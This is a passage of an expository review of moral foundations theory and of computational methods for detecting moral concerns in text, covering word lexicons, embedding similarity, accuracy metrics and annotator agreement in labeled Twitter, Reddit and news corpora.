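# Moral foundations in text: what computational models can and cannot capture

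## Moral foundations theory and what a text can show

In social psychology, moral foundations theory holds that people's judgments of right and wrong draw on several separate kinds of concern, including concern for suffering, for fair treatment and for one's group. Psychologists devised it to explain why moral codes differ between cultures, and it became widely known as an account of why American liberals and conservatives disagree. Researchers who study moral language by computer also usually take their categories from it. They count moral words, train models to label the moral concerns in texts, and ask large language models (the systems behind chatbots) to detect such concerns or to write arguments that appeal to them.

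The original theory has five of these concerns, which it calls foundations. Each has an upheld side, the virtue, and a violated side, the vice. Here is how a campaigner might use each of them to demand that a factory stop dumping waste in a river:

| Foundation | Virtue / vice | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| Care | care / harm | Children who swim in this water are getting sick. |
| Fairness | fairness / cheating | The factory keeps the profit and the people downstream pay for it. |
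| Loyalty | loyalty / betrayal | This is our river, and people who love this town stand up for it. |
| Authority | authority / subversion | The law forbids dumping, and a company must respect the law. |
| Purity | purity / degradation | The waste defiles water that ought to stay clean and unspoiled. |

The factory's defenders could appeal to the same foundations. For instance, they could argue from care that a shutdown would hurt the families who live on its wages. You therefore cannot tell which side a speaker is on just from the foundation they appeal to.

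### Where the theory came from

For decades moral psychologists followed Lawrence Kohlberg, who treated morality as a matter of justice, and later Carol Gilligan, who added care. The anthropologist Richard Shweder objected, from his research in India, that this covered only the concerns most developed in secular Western societies. Elsewhere people also moralize duty, respect, food, sex and prayer. Haidt and Joseph (2004), in *Intuitive ethics*, published the first version of a theory meant to take in all of this. They looked for concerns that turn up in moral codes around the world and for which biologists or psychologists already had an evolutionary explanation. Graham, Haidt and colleagues (2013), in *Moral Foundations Theory*, compare the result to taste: human tongues share a handful of receptors, and cultures build very different cuisines on them. The foundations are innate, on this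 view, in the sense that the mind is "organized in advance of experience" and upbringing then revises the draft. (A researcher can borrow the five categories for labeling text without believing any of that.)

Haidt and Graham soon applied the theory to politics. In *When morality opposes justice* (2007), they proposed that liberals build their morality on care and fairness, while conservatives build theirs on all five foundations. Graham, Haidt and Nosek tested this proposal in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations* (2009). They called care and fairness the individualizing foundations because these protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and purity the binding foundations because these hold groups together.

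Much of the later evidence relies on a survey by the same three psychologists, the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (2008), or MFQ. In the first half, respondents rate how relevant various considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong, such as "whether or not someone suffered emotionally". In the second half, they rate their agreement with statements such as "I am proud of my country's history". Each foundation has six questions, answered from 0 to 5, so scores range from 0 to 30. Two further questions, one of them about whether someone was good at math, are used to identify people who are not paying attention. According to the form, politically moderate Americans score an average of 20.2 for care, 20.5 for fairness, 16.0 for loyalty, 16.5 for authority and 12.6 for purity.

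Using questions of this kind, Graham and colleagues found the pattern they had predicted. In one study, 2,212 volunteers, all U.S. citizens or residents, judged concrete moral statements. Each standard deviation toward the conservative end of the political scale was associated with scores 0.32 standard deviations lower for care, 0.43 lower for fairness, and 0.57 to 0.67 higher for each binding foundation, after controlling for age, gender, income and education. These are differences of degree, since people across the spectrum rated care and fairness as highly relevant, and liberals did not on average dismiss the three binding foundations.

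The binding half of the result is also more robust than the individualizing half. When the researchers asked how much money people would need to do things like kick a dog in the head or renounce their citizenship, conservatives still asked for more than liberals on the binding foundations. But once the analysis controlled for religious attendance and other traits, the liberal lead on care and fairness reversed slightly. The researchers suspect that conservatives are more reluctant to break any moral rule for money. The participants were visitors to research websites who chose to take part, so the exact averages may not hold for the American public.

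### Revisions and objections

In 2012 Haidt suggested adding liberty, with oppression as its vice, to the original five foundations. In 2023 Atari, Haidt and colleagues, in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, split fairness into equality, which covers equal treatment and equal outcomes, and proportionality, which covers rewards that match merit or contribution. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, a description of the people psychologists mostly study.) The revised questionnaire, the MFQ-2, measures these two along with care, loyalty, authority and purity, but not liberty. In a paper, "six foundations" may therefore mean either the original five plus liberty or the six that the MFQ-2 measures.

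The case for splitting fairness into equality and proportionality rests on surveys in 25 populations. In the main study, of 3,902 people in 19 nations, the correlation between the two averaged only .21, ranging from about zero in Belgium to .47 in the United Arab Emirates. It would be close to 1 if they were the same thing and strongly negative if they were opposite ends of one scale. Equality is also stronger on the political left and proportionality on the right. A single "fairness" label for text therefore fails to distinguish the complaint that bosses earn too much from the complaint that idle people get paid.

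The most damaging objection to the theory concerns its structure. If purity is a single foundation, people's answers to the purity questions should rise and fall together, and likewise for the other foundations. Factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of correlated answers, can test this. Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, tested 11,496 people in five studies and found that no previously proposed model fitted adequately. In the model that did fit, care and fairness remained single foundations, but loyalty split into loyalty to clan and loyalty to country, purity split into purity and sanctity, and authority narrowed to hierarchy.

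Defenders have two replies. Graham and colleagues reported early on that five factors fit the data better than one, two or three. This is true of their samples, but they compared only a few models. Doğruyol and colleagues (2019), in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*, found support for the five factors in 30 societies, although individual questions carried different weights in WEIRD and non-WEIRD cultures. But another team gave the same 20-question short form to students in 27 countries and could not get the five-factor model to work across them. Atari and colleagues, who review both studies, side partly with the critics. They note that the five-factor model's fit usually fell well short of the conventional standard, and that questions on the same foundation often agreed too weakly with one another, especially outside the West. They could not say whether the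 fault lay in the theory or only in the questionnaire.

They responded with the new questionnaire, which does better. The six-factor model met two of three common guidelines for fit across the 19 nations. Five of the six foundations passed a test of whether scores mean the same thing from country to country. Purity failed it, so a higher average for purity in one nation than in another may partly reflect how people there read the questions. The division into individualizing and binding foundations shows up clearly in American data, but in 16 of the 19 nations all six foundations formed a single cluster. Ireland and New Zealand set care and equality apart from the rest, and Peru grouped equality with purity. Sorting Kenyan or Japanese posts into "individualizing" and "binding" therefore applies an American division to them.

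Critics also dispute the list of foundations itself. Some think it is too long, and argue that every moral judgment comes down to justice or to perceived harm. Graham and colleagues answer that this makes the theory simpler but less descriptive, since people in many places condemn acts concerning food, sex or clothing that they agree hurt nobody. Other critics think the list is too short. Graham and colleagues write that they do not know how many foundations there are, and that their list will probably change. They offer criteria for adding new ones, such as spread across cultures, quick emotional reactions and a plausible evolutionary origin. This means that finding a missing foundation cannot refute the theory. They say that the failure of any of four broader claims could refute it: that the moral mind has an innate first draft, that culture edits it, that intuition comes before reasoning,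 and that there is more than one foundation.

### Two rival schemes

The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues developed Morality as Cooperation, a theory that starts from the problems people must solve to live together. It derives seven moral domains from these problems: helping family, loyalty to the group, returning favors, bravery, deference to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting property. Family, bravery and property each get their own domain, whereas moral foundations theory folds them into other categories or leaves them out. Purity has no domain of its own. In *The Extended Morality as Cooperation Dictionary (eMACD)*, Malik, Youk and colleagues built a word list based on this theory as an alternative to the lists based on moral foundations.

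The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed a broader scheme of ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). Several of these are not moral concerns in the ordinary sense. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, with compatible ones side by side and conflicting ones opposite. Graham and colleagues find the values closest to care and fairness in one quarter of that circle, and those closest to the binding foundations in the quarter next to it. The schemes overlap, but "security" in one is not equivalent to "authority" in the other, so scores for models trained on different schemes are not directly comparable.

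### Four things a study may measure

In the river example, suppose a candidate for mayor tells a rally that the factory has desecrated sacred waters. The candidate has no religious feeling about rivers, would score 5 out of 30 on purity in a private questionnaire, and chose the words because the town is devout. How much purity is there in the speech?

A study may measure four things about a moral passage, and each needs a different design. The first is the moral words in the text, which a program can count using a word list. Here it would find "desecrated" and "sacred", which belong on any purity list. The second is the moral concern that readers see, which requires a panel of readers. Of three people asked to label the passage, perhaps two would say purity and one would say care, because the line followed a story about sick children. The third is the writer's values. The passage reveals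 very little about these, so researchers need a questionnaire that the writer fills in. The fourth is the effect on the audience. The transcript cannot show whether the crowd warmed to the line or found it hollow, so researchers need an experiment in which different people hear different versions.

The first two diverged in one of the earliest studies of this kind. Graham and colleagues compared 69 sermons from Unitarian churches, which are liberal, with 34 from Southern Baptist churches, which are conservative. They had tried party convention speeches first, but found them too full of policy and appeals to the political center. Against their prediction, loyalty words were more common in the liberal sermons, at 0.52 percent of all words against 0.22 percent. Raters who did not know where a passage came from then read the most telling words in context and scored each use from −1, for rejecting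 the foundation, to 1, for supporting it. On this measure, the Baptist sermons scored higher on loyalty, .44 to .26. Unitarian preachers had often used loyalty words like "individual" to praise independence from the group. Similarly, the program had counted an authority word when one of them warned listeners not to let "government authority tell you what to believe".

A large replication has since found much smaller differences between liberal and conservative moral language, but the problem with the word counts does not depend on the size of those differences. The raters could judge what a preacher's sentence supported, but they had no access to the third and fourth things, what the preacher privately valued and what the congregation made of the sentence. Even a questionnaire measures private values only indirectly. Graham and colleagues describe answers to the relevance questions as people's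 theories about their own moral judgment, which may differ from how they actually judge.

### Measures of accuracy

Most studies of automatic detection treat the second of the four, the concern readers see, as the right answer. People label a set of texts, a classifier (a model that predicts which foundations a text expresses) labels the same texts, and the researchers compare the two sets of labels. For example, readers might find purity in 20 of 100 posts, while the classifier flags 16 posts for purity, including 12 of the readers' 20.

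Precision is the share of flags that are right: 12 of 16, or 75 percent. Recall is the share of true cases that the classifier finds: 12 of 20, or 60 percent. The false negative rate is the share it misses, 8 of 20, or 40 percent, and always equals one minus recall. F1 combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × (0.75 × 0.60) / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a classifier cannot get a good F1 by flagging every post or by flagging only the most obvious one. Accuracy is less useful here because a program that flags nothing would still classify 80 of the 100 posts correctly.

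Many classifiers give each post a score and flag it if the score passes some cutoff. AUC doesn't depend on that cutoff. To calculate it, we pair each of the 20 purity posts with each of the 80 others, which makes 1,600 pairs, and count how often the purity post has the higher score. If it does in 1,360 pairs, the AUC is 0.85, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The two kinds of number can diverge sharply when a foundation is rare. In the example, the classifier wrongly flagged 4 of the 80 posts without purity, or 5 percent. If it had the same error rates on posts with and without purity in a set of 1,000, of which only 20 express purity, it would still find 12 of the 20 but would raise 49 false alarms among the other 980. Precision would fall from 75 to about 20 percent and F1 from 0.67 to about 0.30, while the AUC would stay at 0.85.

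## Counting moral words and measuring word similarity

The sermon study used the oldest computational method for finding moral concerns, which is to list moral words and count how often they occur. The list, called a lexicon or dictionary, links each word to one or more foundations, sometimes with a weight. Word counting was still the most popular method when Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested it against the alternatives in *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*. A second family of methods compares the meaning of a whole text with that of a few moral words, so a text can score high without containing any of them.

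### How a word count works

A word-counting program scores the sentence "They suffer because of us" by looking up each word in a dictionary. The original Moral Foundations Dictionary (MFD) lists the stem "suffer" on the vice side of care, and a stem matches any word that begins with it, such as "suffers" or "suffering". The other four words match nothing. The program divides each foundation's count by the number of words in the text, so one match in five words gives the sentence a score of 0.20 for care and 0 for every other foundation.

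Researchers have to choose whether to count virtue and vice words separately or together, and whether to report the share of words that match or treat a text as expressing a foundation if it contains any match. Some words belong to two foundations, such as "exploit", which the MFD lists under both care and purity. Researchers usually count such a word once for each foundation.

Counting words ignores their order and any negation, so "Nobody suffers because of us" also gets a point for care. That may be harmless if the question is whether a text touches on care, since denying harm still does. But it matters a great deal if the question is what the speaker supports. The Unitarian preacher, for example, raised the count for authority by warning his listeners about government authority.

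### How researchers built the lexicons

Jesse Graham and Jonathan Haidt compiled the original MFD by hand for the sermon study by Graham and colleagues, using thesauruses and conversations with colleagues. They released it for general use in 2012. Its 325 entries, many of them stems, expand to 591 words. For example, the stem "venerat" covers "venerated" and "veneration" and counts toward authority. Stems shorten the list but can match the wrong words. In *Moral-Language Use by U.S. Political Elites*, the psychologists Wang and Inbar (2020) give the example of the stem "happ", which matches "happy" and "happiness" but also "happened" and "happenstance".

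Jeremy Frimer, Haidt, Graham and two colleagues then used a word embedding to make a larger version, MFD 2.0. A word embedding is a table that gives each word a vector, a long list of numbers that a program has learned from the contexts in which the word occurs. Words that occur in similar contexts, like "car" and "automobile", get similar vectors. The researchers started with words they considered typical of each foundation, searched the embedding for words with similar vectors, and decided by hand which to keep, ending up with 2,104 words. The new list consists mostly of full words, which avoids accidental matches like "happenstance" but misses some word forms. Nguyen and colleagues point out that it has four forms of "desecrate", but has "deify" without "deified". A program can partly make up for this by reducing each word in the text to its base form before looking it up.

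In both lists a word either belongs to a foundation or does not, so "genocide" and "discomfort" each add one to the care count. Araque, Gatti and Kalimeri tried to capture differences in strength between such words in *MoralStrength* (2020). They used a database of synonyms to extend the original MFD to about 1,000 words, and asked people recruited online to rate how strongly each word expresses the virtue or vice of its foundation.

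All three of these lists begin with words that a few experts thought of. In *The extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (eMFD)*, Hopp, Fisher and colleagues (2020) argued that because the theory treats moral judgments as quick intuitions, a few academics deliberating over isolated words are poorly placed to find the words that trigger those intuitions in the general public. They recruited 854 people in the United States and gave each person 15 randomly chosen news articles. Each article came with one randomly assigned foundation, and participants highlighted every passage that reflected it. After excluding very short highlights and people who didn't finish or spent too little time on the task, the researchers had 36,011 highlights by 510 people in 991 articles.

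They then gave each word a weight for each foundation:

weight of a word for a foundation = (number of times annotators highlighted the word for that foundation) / (number of times annotators assigned to that foundation saw the word)

An annotator is a person who labels texts with the moral foundations they see. In the paper's example, if annotators looking for care saw "kill" 500 times and highlighted it 400 times, its weight for care would be 400/500 = 0.8. Hopp and colleagues kept only words that annotators had highlighted at least five times for some foundation and had seen at least ten times for each foundation assigned. This left 3,270 words with five weights each. For virtue and vice, they used a separate program that rates how positive or negative a passage is, from −1 to 1. Each word also has five of these ratings, one for each foundation, averaged over the highlights it appeared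 in.

To score a text, a program looks up each word and averages the weights of the words it finds. "Suffer" has a weight of 0.32 for care, which means that annotators looking for care highlighted the word about a third of the times they came across it. The other words in "They suffer because of us" are function words, which the program discards, so the sentence scores 0.32 for care. It also gets a score for each of the other four foundations, because "suffer" has a weight for all five.

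The 0.20 from the word count measures how much of the text consists of moral words, while this 0.32 measures how moral the matching words are on average, so the two are not on the same scale. Adding 20 words that appear in neither lexicon to the sentence would lower the word-count score to 1/25, or 0.04, but leave the eMFD score at 0.32.

A drawback of highlighting passages is that every content word in them gets some credit, whether or not it was the reason for the highlight. The words with the highest weights for care include "cruel" and "tortured", but also "pocket", "income" and "drivers". Those for purity include "sacred", but also "swamp", "rigged" and "tissue". "Swamp" is presumably there because the articles date from November 2016 to January 2017, when Donald Trump had just won an election on the slogan "drain the swamp". The word would also raise the purity score of an article about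 wetlands.

Malik and colleagues used the same highlighting platform to build the eMACD, the lexicon for Morality as Cooperation. They tested it in ten analyses of news, journal entries, presidential speeches, social media and movies, and found that it did better than earlier dictionaries, including the eMFD, in most cases. Like Hopp and colleagues with the eMFD, they were evaluating their own dictionary.

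### Measuring similarity instead of counting

Most short texts contain few or no words from any moral word list, so a tweet can express strong moral concern and still score zero. Distributed dictionary representations (DDR), a method Garten and colleagues published in 2018, uses word vectors to get around this problem.

1. Choose a few seed words for a foundation and average their vectors. For the vice side of care, Wang and Inbar use "suffer", "cruel", "hurt" and "harm".
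2. Average the vectors of all the words in the text.
3. Calculate the cosine of the angle between the two averages.

If **a** is the average for the seed words and **b** the average for the text, then

cosine = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| × |**b**|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching numbers, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

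Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose, with invented values, that the four seed words average out to (3, 1.5). Suppose also that "suffer" is (3, 1), and that the function words in "They suffer because of us" pull the average for the sentence down to (1, 2). The top of the fraction is 3 × 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 6. The lengths are about 3.35 and 2.24, which multiply to 7.5. The cosine is 6/7.5 = 0.80. On its own, "suffer" would have scored 0.99. Every word in the text affects the result, including the ones with no moral content, so a single moral word in a long paragraph is heavily diluted. (Some versions of DDR first scale all word vectors to the same length.)

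The advantage of DDR is that the text need not contain any seed words. Wang and Inbar explain that a text with the word "car" can be rated highly similar to a dictionary consisting of "automobile", "auto" and "vehicle". Researchers can therefore use four or eight well-chosen words where a word count needs hundreds. But the choice of those few words matters more, and an average does not record word order or who did what to whom. DDR also has difficulty with opposites. "Obey" and "disobey" occur in much the same contexts, so their vectors tend to be close, and a text about one will look similar to a text about the other.

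A cosine is also harder to interpret than a count. A word-count score of 0.20 means that one word in five is on the list, but a cosine of 0.20 means little until you compare it with the cosines of other texts, computed with the same embedding and seed words.

### Testing the scores against readers

The most direct test of these methods is to compare their scores with readers' labels. Nguyen and colleagues did this with tweets, Reddit comments and sentences from news articles that annotators had already labeled. They counted a foundation as present if at least one annotator had marked it. The table gives the AUC for each method. Guessing would score 0.5.

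| Foundation | MFD | MFD 2.0 | eMFD | DDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Fairness | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Loyalty | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Authority | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Purity | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

The best of these results, 0.69 for care under the eMFD, is closer to guessing than to a perfect 1. Newer lexicons do slightly better than older ones, except on authority. The eMFD had an advantage on the news sentences, which came from the same articles and highlights that Hopp and colleagues had used to calculate its weights. Word counts were often only marginally better than guessing on a separate collection of one-line rules about how to behave, which average fewer than eight words. Mformer, a classifier that Nguyen and colleagues trained themselves, did much better on both sets.

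DDR's poor showing is surprising because it had done well in earlier tests. Wang and Inbar report that when Garten and colleagues compared several automated methods with human coders on moral language in tweets, DDR agreed with the coders most closely, well ahead of word counting with the full MFD. Wang and Inbar ran a similar check on a subset of the tweets from their own study of the language of members of Congress, and DDR achieved a mean F1 of 0.865.

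The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because one is an F1 and the other an AUC. But the methods also used seed words differently, which may explain much of the gap. Wang and Inbar scored virtue and vice separately, with four seed words for each. Nguyen and colleagues merged them, so their seed words for care included both "kindness", "compassion", "nurture" and "empathy" and "suffer", "cruel", "hurt" and "harm". The average of such a mixture may not be close to anything people write. They also used a different embedding, trained on Twitter instead of Google News. Nobody seems to have varied these choices one at a time, so a study that uses DDR needs its own check against human readers, like the one in Wang and Inbar's study.

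### Testing the scores against news and politics

Hopp and colleagues took a different approach to validating the eMFD. Using 1,985 news articles that their annotators had not seen, they tested whether its scores relate to other variables as the theory would predict.

One test compared the eMFD's care score with the topics of the articles, which a large database of world news had assigned from its own keywords. The score correlated .36 with articles being about killing and .28 with articles being about wounding. Hopp and colleagues consider the stronger correlation for killing a sign of quality, because killing is the graver matter. The older lists gave about the same correlation for killing (.37) and a slightly higher one for wounding (.39 to .40), so the eMFD was no better at finding articles about violence. Only the difference between its correlations for the two topics counts in its favor,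 and just 169 of the articles were about wounding.

Another test measured how well the scores predicted the number of times people shared an article on Facebook. The researchers removed articles that nobody had shared and the most-shared tenth, which left 1,607. The eMFD scores explained 2.9 percent of the variation in the (logarithmic) number of shares, compared with 0.8 percent for the MFD and 0.7 percent for MFD 2.0. This is a fourfold improvement, as the paper says, but about 97 percent of the variation remains unexplained. Purity was an especially strong predictor, and the researchers found that many of the words responsible had to do with sexual violence, racism and exploitation. People may share articles about these topics more often, whatever moral language the journalist uses.

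The third test compared news outlets. Articles from Breitbart, on the far right, scored higher on loyalty and authority, and those from *The Huffington Post*, on the left, scored higher on care and fairness. *The New York Times* was more balanced. The two older lexicons produced similar patterns, but the eMFD separated the outlets most clearly. Hopp and colleagues took this as evidence that it works better, though they later describe the differences as slight.

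This last argument depends on liberals and conservatives using different moral words. Frimer (2019), in *Do liberals and conservatives use different moral languages?*, tested that assumption by repeating the sermon study twice in religious settings and extending it six times to politics, the media and organizations. On average, 30 percent of the original findings replicated, and the effects were 38 times smaller than in the original. When Frimer combined the data, with a total sample of 303,680, conservatives used more purity words (r = .14) and slightly more authority words (r = .05). They used fewer loyalty words (r = −.08), the opposite of the prediction. There was no reliable difference for care and fairness words. Even the largest correlation corresponds to only 2 percent of the variation in how often people use purity words.

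Wang and Inbar note that the link between ideology and moral language was inconsistent in Frimer's political texts, which included State of the Union addresses, speeches in Congress and party platforms, and that it changed with the dictionary. They think this is partly because many of the listed words are rare. If most words on a list hardly ever occur, a few common ones determine the result, so it matters a lot whether the list includes them.

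For a 2012 blog post, *Which party owns which words?*, Haidt looked up how often each party used certain words in the Congressional Record. He first chose "respect" as one of his two words for authority, but Democrats used it more, against his prediction. A reader objected that liberals often call for respect for the dignity of individuals. Haidt agreed and replaced it with "obedience", which Republicans used more, as predicted. The objection was reasonable and he was open about the change, but both words are plausible choices for a list of authority words, and they give opposite results. His other word, "authority", showed no difference between the parties. Its most recent uses included a reference to "a leading authority of Islamic culture", where the word means an expert rather than someone to be obeyed.

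A larger gap between liberal and conservative texts is weak evidence that one lexicon is better than another. The lexicon with the larger gap may be more sensitive to a real difference, or it may contain words that one side uses more for other reasons.

### Where word counts go wrong

Nguyen and colleagues have made the most detailed case against the lexicons. They began by comparing the lists. The MFD and MFD 2.0 have only 281 words in common, less than half of the older list, even though some of the same people worked on both. The eMFD overlaps little with either, and 89.5 percent of its words are in neither list.

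This last figure is less worrying than it sounds because the eMFD deliberately includes many ordinary words with low weights, such as "income", that no expert would have put on a moral list. The lexicons also disagree about whole texts, which is more troubling. When Hopp and colleagues scored their news articles with both the eMFD and MFD 2.0, the correlations between scores for the same foundation ranged from only .16 for betrayal to .62 for harm. With agreement this poor, a researcher would want to know which lexicon is wrong before using either.

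Counts of moral words also rise with the length of a text. Nguyen and colleagues scored 6,800 posts about family from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The correlation between a post's length and its number of matching words was 0.59 for the MFD, 0.72 for MFD 2.0 and 0.98 for the eMFD. The eMFD correlation is so high that nearly the same share of words must match in every post, whatever its topic. Nguyen and colleagues recommend dividing the number of matches by the length of the post, which removes this effect.

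The problem gets worse when a researcher treats any match as a sign that the foundation is present. In one post in the collection, about 140 words long, someone who has given up on a sister addicted to meth writes that the sister "refuses to let anyone help her". MFD 2.0 lists "refuse" under authority, so this one word is enough for the post to count as one about authority. Most readers would probably say that it is about care or loyalty to family.

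Some entries also reflect the assumptions of the people who chose them. MFD 2.0 lists "father" under authority and "mother" under care. Both words are among the most common matches in the family posts, and they visibly affect the results. Posts that mention a father score much higher on authority and lower on care than posts that mention a mother. When Nguyen and colleagues scored the same posts with Mformer, they found no significant difference between the two groups, which suggests that most of the gap comes from the list rather than from how people write about fathers and mothers. A study of gender roles that used MFD 2.0 on these posts would largely reproduce the assumptions built into the lexicon.

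These errors can change a study's conclusions. Some of the same researchers had earlier used MFD 2.0 to find which foundations mattered in different kinds of conflict on the forum. They found that every foundation except fairness was prominent in posts about family and marriage. When they repeated the analysis with Mformer, only loyalty stood out, and the results changed for most of the study's 47 topics. Other researchers had used the MFD on tweets about Donald Trump and found no link between a tweet's foundations and whether its author supported him. With Mformer, Nguyen and colleagues found a link for care, loyalty and authority. They suspect that many of the tweets were too short to contain any word on the list, so the MFD scored them as having no moral content. Mformer makes mistakes too, so its results are not necessarily right. But at least one of each pair of conclusions must be wrong,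 and readers of the original studies could not have told whether the published one was.

Hopp and colleagues had anticipated some of these complaints. They advise caution with headlines, tweets and texts very different from news. Their software also partly addresses the neglect of grammar, since it can identify who performs an action and who is its target. In a sentence saying that the United States condemned North Korea, it links "condemned" to the United States as the agent and to North Korea as the target. In their news articles, the most frequent moral words with Trump as the agent were "promised", "vowed", "threatened" and "pledged", while those with Trump as the target included "criticized", "attacked" and "accused". They present this as a demonstration that needs further testing.

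### When a lexicon is still worth using

One reason people keep using lexicons despite these faults is that anyone can see how a score came about. If a speech scores high on purity, a researcher can print the words that matched and check each of them in context. Nguyen and colleagues could find the entries for "father" and "mother" because they could read the list. A similar bias in a trained classifier would be spread over millions of numbers, and someone would have to think of testing for it.

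Lexicons also require no training or special hardware, so they can be applied to very large collections of text. The GDELT Project's *A 3.5 Year 634 Million Article Historical Backfile* provides eMFD scores for 634 million news articles. The results are easy to reproduce, because the same list applied to the same text always gives the same score, provided that researchers say which version they used and how they split and counted the words. Ready-made versions make this simpler. For instance, *data_dictionary_MFD* packages MFD 2.0 for the programming language R, with a note that the lexicon's authors recommend it over the first version.

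How much these advantages matter depends on the question. No method is better than a word count for finding out how often politicians say "sacred" or "betray". Problems arise when researchers use the count to estimate what readers would see in the text or what the writer values. Random errors cancel out over millions of texts, but an entry like "father" shifts the score of every text that contains it in the same direction, and a larger collection only makes the false result look more certain. Researchers can partly guard against this by repeating the analysis with a second lexicon, finding out which few words produce most of the matches, and having people label a sample of the texts.

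The lists can also be combined with newer methods. In *MoVa*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) used large language models to label the foundations in tweets, news sentences and Reddit comments, and added words from lexicons to some versions of the prompt. They tried three ways of selecting and weighting the words, but none significantly improved on a plain prompt that asked for all five foundations at once. Language models already learn from large amounts of text which words go with cruelty or betrayal, so a list of such words probably adds little.

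## Human annotators and how their disagreement becomes a label

To show that lexicons do little better than guessing, Nguyen and colleagues needed texts in which people had already labeled the moral foundations. Those people often disagreed. If one reader sees purity in a tweet and two others see nothing moral in it, a researcher has to turn their three answers into one label before calculating an F1 or an AUC. Researchers can do this in several ways, which can give very different results.

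### The three main collections

Much of the work on detecting moral foundations uses three collections of labeled English texts. *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* (Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues, 2020) contains 35,108 tweets on seven topics, including Black Lives Matter, the 2016 presidential election, Hurricane Sandy and #MeToo. At least three trained annotators read each tweet. They could give it one or more of ten labels, one for each virtue and each vice, or mark it as non-moral.

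Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022), in *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, did something similar for 16,123 comments on American politics, French politics and everyday life. They split fairness into equality and proportionality, as the MFQ-2 does, and used a single label for the virtue and vice of a foundation. They also added a label for "thin morality", which covers moral judgments not tied to any particular foundation, such as "that was just wrong".

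The third collection consists of the news highlights behind the eMFD, which came from crowd workers rather than trained students.

Sources disagree about how many people did the labeling. Hoover and colleagues describe 13 annotators, all undergraduates. Trager and colleagues trained 27 undergraduates for two months, then chose five of them to do most of the work, partly because they agreed well with the others. Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, later analyzed versions of all three collections with somewhat different numbers:

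| Collection | Texts | Annotators | Labelings per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 33,686 | 23 | 3.8 |
| Reddit | 17,885 | 6 | 3.4 |
| News | 54,867 | 654 | 1.3 |

Moral language is rare, so both teams used DDR to find tweets and comments that resembled moral seed words. For each topic, Hoover and colleagues took the 500 tweets with the highest score for each virtue and vice, and added 500 with scores close to zero. Half of the Reddit comments come from the top 5 percent for some foundation. Because neither collection is a random sample, you can't use them to estimate how common moral language is on Twitter or Reddit.

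The annotators were not a random sample. Ten of the 13 Twitter annotators called themselves liberal to some degree, and two called themselves conservative. As a group, the 13 averaged 1.46 out of 5 on the purity questions of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, compared with about 2.1 for politically moderate Americans, and they also scored lower than the moderates on loyalty and authority. The Reddit annotators leaned liberal too. Hoover and colleagues suspected that an annotator's politics affects how they label political tweets, but had not yet tested this.

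### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is how often two annotators give the same answer. For a rare foundation this is misleading, because two people who nearly always answer "no" will nearly always agree. Researchers use three statistics that correct for different things:

| Statistic | Formula | What it corrects for |
|---|---|---|
| Fleiss's kappa | (A − C) / (1 − C) | Agreement by chance, given how often annotators use the label |
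| PABAK | 2A − 1 | Kappa's tendency to fall when a label is rare or very common, or when some annotators use it more than others |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − D / E | Agreement by chance, when different people labeled different texts |

A is the observed agreement, C is the agreement expected by chance, and D and E are the observed and expected disagreement. All three statistics equal 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa and alpha are 0 if annotators agree only as often as expected by chance. PABAK (prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa) does not account for how often annotators use a label and always sets chance agreement at one half.

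PABAK looks high for rare foundations. In the tweets that Hoover and colleagues took from an earlier study of hate speech, the virtue side of purity has a kappa of .10 and a PABAK of .98. That PABAK means that annotators agreed 99 percent of the time, but at least half of the annotators saw purity in only 6 of the 4,961 tweets, so almost all of this agreement was about its absence. If two people each ticked purity at random for one tweet in 200, they would disagree on about 1 percent of the tweets. Their PABAK would also be .98, but their kappa would be 0.

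Skorski and Landowska report these PABAK scores for the three collections:

| Foundation | Twitter | Reddit | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | .71 | .67 | .33 |
| Fairness | .63 | .64 | .36 |
| Loyalty | .62 | .82 | .38 |
| Authority | .52 | .78 | .41 |
| Purity | .58 | .83 | .44 |
| Any foundation | .34 | .38 | 1.00 |

On Reddit, agreement seems to be best for purity and loyalty, but these are also the rarest foundations there. At least half of the annotators saw purity in 323 comments and care in 2,032. The news collection has a perfect score for "any foundation" because it contains only passages that somebody highlighted, so every passage has at least one moral label.

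In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) measured agreement in the Twitter collection with Krippendorff's alpha, which suits data where few annotators labeled the same tweets. They found low to moderate agreement on every foundation, with noticeably lower agreement on authority, loyalty and purity than on care and fairness. They interpret the lower agreement as a sign that those three, the binding foundations, are more subjective.

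Agreement also varies by topic. In Hoover and colleagues' data, kappa for the virtue side of authority is .54 in the Black Lives Matter tweets but −.01, slightly worse than chance, in tweets about the Baltimore protests. Only 17 of the 5,593 Baltimore tweets received that label from at least half of their annotators. A low average kappa for authority may therefore partly reflect topics in which authority rarely appears.

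### Three ways to combine the answers

The most inclusive aggregation rule, which Nguyen and colleagues used to test the lexicons, counts a foundation as present if any annotator marked it.

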